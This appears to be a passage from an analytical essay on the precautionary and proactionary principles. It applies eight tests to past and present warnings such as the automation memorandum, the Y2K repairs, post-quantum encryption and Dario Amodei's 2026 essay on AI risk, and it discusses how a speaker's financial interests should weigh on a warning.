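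Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They removed the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

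In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak versions of the principle a truism, because people already buy smoke detectors without expecting a fire. He still finds them useful against anyone who demands certainty before acting. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. The weak versions remove that excuse for inaction, but a government can't use them to decide which measure to take.

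### Sunstein's objection to the strong version

Sunstein defines the strong version of the precautionary principle as requiring regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids regulation as well as inaction. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Requiring long trials of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it.

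Sunstein also discusses arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. That is at least $40 million per life at the low estimate of lives saved and about $1.8 million at the high estimate. Higher water bills might also have led some people to dig private wells with even more arsenic in the water.

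He thinks people overlook such trade-offs because they look at one risk at a time. Losing something they have also bothers them more than missing a benefit they never had.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that putting the burden of proof on firms makes them research the risks of their products. This is an advantage, because a firm that can sell a product until someone proves it harmful has little reason to look for harm. But the burden of proof only determines who should gather the evidence. A regulator must still decide what to do when both the product and a ban on it could kill people.

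### Making the principle consistent

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel treats the precautionary principle as a rule with three blanks: if the evidence is this strong and the harm is this serious, take this precaution. People can fill the blanks differently in each case, but the precaution must be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it doesn't also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

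Suppose a government bans anything that might cause a catastrophe. It bans nuclear power, but burning more coal to replace it might also cause a catastrophe, so the rule forbids that ban too. The government could instead act only when there is good scientific evidence of harm. If the damage from coal meets that standard and the risk of a nuclear catastrophe doesn't, the new rule favours keeping the reactors.

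The 1964 proposal to control the speed of automation has the same problem as the first rule. If a speculative fear of mass poverty justifies slowing automation, then an equally speculative fear that low productivity will keep people poor justifies not slowing it.

Steel's approach answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. But people still have to estimate how much harm a restriction would do, and they may disagree about that as much as they do about the technology. Advocates can also choose the rule's terms to get the answer they want. This is harder if they have to write the rule down first and then apply it to their own remedy.

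### Limiting the principle to catastrophes

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, avoids paralysis by applying the principle to fewer cases. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is too cautious on its own. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on events, and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first option because its worst outcome is one point better, even though the second could yield 15.

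Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The feared results are realistic.

The philosopher Hopster reports that scholars who disagree about much else all seem to think a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, find that more and more people favour a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes.

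Gardiner's conditions fit the replacement of encryption fairly well. Nobody knows when the old codes will fail, keeping them does little except save money, and exposing a government's or a hospital's secrets could be unacceptable. The conditions don't fit a general ban on AI, because most people care a lot about better medicine and higher incomes. Steel objects that when the conditions are met, the decision is so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. He is right that they help little with difficult trade-offs, but they can show which decisions are easy.

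### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More starts from the opposite position. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. More asks regulators to count lost benefits as fully as direct harms, to treat natural and technological risks alike, and to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. He argues that widespread precaution in the past would have left people without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. Econlib (2007) defends his principle by arguing that prevented progress is as much a loss as visible damage, even though people never see it.

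More's criticism is partly aimed at an extreme rule that would allow no new technology until someone had proved it harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view of precaution a common misconception, since precaution usually requires evidence of safety up to a certain standard. More's own priorities also work poorly for sudden shocks. A ministry that always puts immediate threats before distant ones may never start a training system that takes five years to build.

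But his burden of proof applies only to restrictions. A government that repairs its benefit system or stockpiles supplies doesn't limit anyone's freedom to innovate, so More's principle leaves room for most preparation. He also recommends safeguards that would improve any response. Decision makers should consult disinterested experts, have someone argue the opposite case (much like Quiggin's official sceptic), and set a trigger for reconsidering the decision.

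### Eight tests

People can use the best parts of both principles without deciding who should bear the burden of proof. When they hear a warning and a proposed response, they can ask:

1. Have the advocates explained how the harm would come about, in steps that others can check?
2. Does their confidence match the evidence?
3. Would the measure come too late if people waited for better evidence?
4. Is its cost in proportion to the risk, counting any harm the measure itself may do?
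5. Can people stop or undo it if the warning proves wrong?
6. Is it useful even if no shock comes?
7. Can the public see who gains if people believe the warning?
8. Has anyone said what result or date would end the effort?

The first two questions are the best guide to alarmism, which is a fault in the warning. Most of the others are about the response, which can be excessive even when the warning is careful.

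Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, although the average loss from that risk is $19.80. This preference can justify paying a little more for a measure than the average loss it prevents, but not a hundred times as much.

The size of the response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall requires less evidence for measures that also reveal more about the threat. A small trial of wage insurance would be one such measure.

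### The seven cases compared

The table judges each case by what its advocates mainly proposed. "Unclear" means that the proposal was too general to judge.

| Test | Automation memorandum | Year 2000 repairs | New encryption | Intelligence explosion | Economists' statement | RAND games | Transition insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism explained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Assumed | Not needed |
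| Confidence fits evidence | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
| Waiting would be too late | No | For critical systems | For lasting secrets | For treaties | Unclear | For new laws and plans | For setting it up |
| Cost in proportion | No | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Mostly |
| Useful without a shock | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
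| Interests visible | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Condition for stopping | No | Yes | No | No | No | Not needed | Yes |

These ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because one serious failure can outweigh several passes. For example, most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse propose for an intelligence explosion is cheap and easy to reverse, but one proposal, speeding up AI software now, would be risky and irreversible, and the merits of the others don't justify it.

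The automation memorandum passes the first test but fails the second and third. It explained clearly how machines would cause unemployment. A clear explanation can still be wrong, but this one was useful because the commission could check it. The memorandum fails the third test because the commission's findings suggested that there was time to wait for evidence before guaranteeing everyone an income.

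The year 2000 computer repairs pass some tests and fail others because they covered very different systems. Repairing a bank's payment system in advance passes nearly every test, while replacing office equipment because it might contain a faulty chip fails on cost. Testing each large expense separately is better, since a single verdict on all the repairs would hide this difference.

The new encryption does well except on the last test. Officials have set deadlines for finishing the work but haven't said what evidence would justify slowing it down. This matters most for old equipment that is expensive to replace, for which officials could name in advance the findings about quantum computers that would extend the deadline.

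The economists' statement shows a weakness in the second test. Its signatories wrote that AI "may" become much more powerful and "could" transform the economy. Those claims are hard to call overconfident, but they are also hard to refute because they are compatible with almost any outcome. The statement also names no specific measure, so nobody can judge cost or reversibility. The signatories were only partly open about their interests, since the press release listed Korinek under his university although he was on leave to work for Anthropic.

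The RAND games and transition insurance do well because neither depends much on a forecast. Responses like these can be sensible even when the evidence for the warning is weak.

### Three questions about a warning

People who call a warning alarmist may mean that the harm never came, that the evidence was weak at the time, or that the response cost too much. It helps to ask separately whether the warning was true, whether it was reasonable at the time, and whether the response was proportionate.

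The warning about automation was wrong about the 1960s. High unemployment made some concern reasonable in 1964, but it did not justify certainty. Using licenses to control the pace of automation would have been a poor response even to a reasonable worry.

Programmers were right that the year 2000 bug existed and would cause failures, but those who forecast a worldwide recession were wrong. Warnings about embedded chips were more reasonable in 1998 than after the tests of late 1999, so people should reassess a warning each time someone repeats it. The response was right for critical systems but excessive for many others.

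Nobody yet knows whether a quantum computer will break today's encryption, but in the meantime governments can and must judge whether the warning is reasonable and whether the response fits it.

### Amodei's attempt to warn without alarmism

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning that tries to meet several of these standards. He describes AI that would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, and says it could be only one or two years away. He fears that such AI could escape control, help small groups kill millions, help a government or company seize power, and disrupt the economy. He also expects rapid progress to cause problems that nobody has foreseen. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay more valuable for its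 remedies than for its warnings.

He rejects "doomerism", meaning the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. He thinks some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that their demands for extreme action without enough evidence led to a backlash. He also acknowledges that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the dangers may never appear.

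Amodei therefore wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". He would start with laws requiring leading AI companies to disclose how they test their models and what problems they find. He supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He would tighten the rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared. His proposed ban on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China is much broader, although he defends it as simple and effective.

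The essay does best on the first test. Amodei gives four reasons why AI may disrupt work more than earlier technologies did:

- It is improving faster than people can retrain.
- It can do many kinds of mental work at once, so a displaced junior lawyer can't easily move into finance or consulting.
- It tends to overtake less able workers first, and ability is harder to change than skills.
- Developers quickly train it on the tasks it still does badly, which removes the gaps that would otherwise leave work for people.

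Other researchers can check each of these claims. They can also check his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, since that period ends in 2030.

He is less consistent about how confident he is. He says nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but he also sees "a very strong chance" that powerful AI will arrive within a few years. Later he writes that "in the end AI will be able to do everything". A reader could see the essay as either cautious planning or a confident forecast.

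Amodei comes close to saying when precautions should be relaxed. He says an honest search for danger must also be able to find "evidence of a lack of danger", but he doesn't describe what such evidence would look like. He is equally vague about what would justify stronger rules. People can therefore use his caution for their own purposes. An article in Lawfare, for example, cites his call for humility while criticising state and federal bills that treat AI as a static technology.

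Waiting for evidence of "imminent" danger may also leave too little time to pass a law. Legislators could reduce this risk by drafting the stronger rules now and specifying what would trigger them.

Writers who are more worried than Amodei think he is too hard on them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi objects that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and misstates the arguments of people he doesn't name. Zvi agrees that narrow measures are best, but only if they are enough. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses AI companies of reversing the burden of proof by asking critics to prove that the companies' work will destroy the world, when the companies should have to show that it won't. The Wingspread group and More also disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

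Zvi is more worried than Amodei about the danger of AI, but he gives less than a 10% chance that AI as powerful as Amodei describes will exist by the end of 2027. A warning can be alarmist about the date without being alarmist about the size of the harm, so testing the two claims separately helps.

### Warnings from people who stand to gain

Quartz called the timing of Amodei's essay "marketing-grade", because Anthropic released a product update the same day. It said he was asking society to restrain a technology his company was racing to sell, though it acknowledged that his argument might be sincere.

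An AI company can profit from both hype and fear. Investors and customers may pay more for a product that its maker describes as world-changing, and a product that could endanger the world also sounds powerful. Fear may also lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow but a new competitor can't, as Cochrane warned. But fear can also hurt the company by provoking bans or driving customers away. A company that played down the danger would have a financial motive too, since it might avoid regulation. If critics can explain anything a company says by its financial interest, they can't use that interest to identify which statements are false.

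A warning from someone who profits from fear deserves less weight than one from an independent expert. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. An independent expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. An executive who profits from fear might give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't, so the executive's warning should raise the estimate only to about 22%.

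The executive's warning is weak evidence of the danger, and it would count as evidence against the danger only if the executive were more likely to give it when there was none. The calculation covers only the fact that the executive spoke. If the executive publishes an experiment and other researchers get the same result, they have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

People who raise an alarm and people who dismiss it can both have interests at stake, so it would be unfair to check only one side. Sunstein notes that European farmers have used the idea of precaution to keep out American competitors, who rely more on genetically modified crops. He also notes that well-organised groups exploit the public's wish for certainty when they want to avoid regulation.

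A sensible first step is to check the claims that would benefit the speaker most. The disclosure laws Amodei supports apply to Anthropic and exempt small firms, so they are weak evidence of a company using fear to shut out new competitors. Keeping chips from China, which he also calls for, would slow some of Anthropic's rivals, so that proposal deserves a closer look, though it may still be right.

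Amodei's claim that stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" deserves the most careful check because it allows his company to keep building a technology he considers dangerous. He argues that rivals would build it nearly as fast if one company stopped, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if all democratic ones stopped. Outsiders can test parts of this argument without judging his sincerity. They can check how far other developers lag behind the leaders, how much chip supply limits them, and whether inspectors could detect a large data centre that broke an agreement. Amodei says that the public should watch AI companies carefully.
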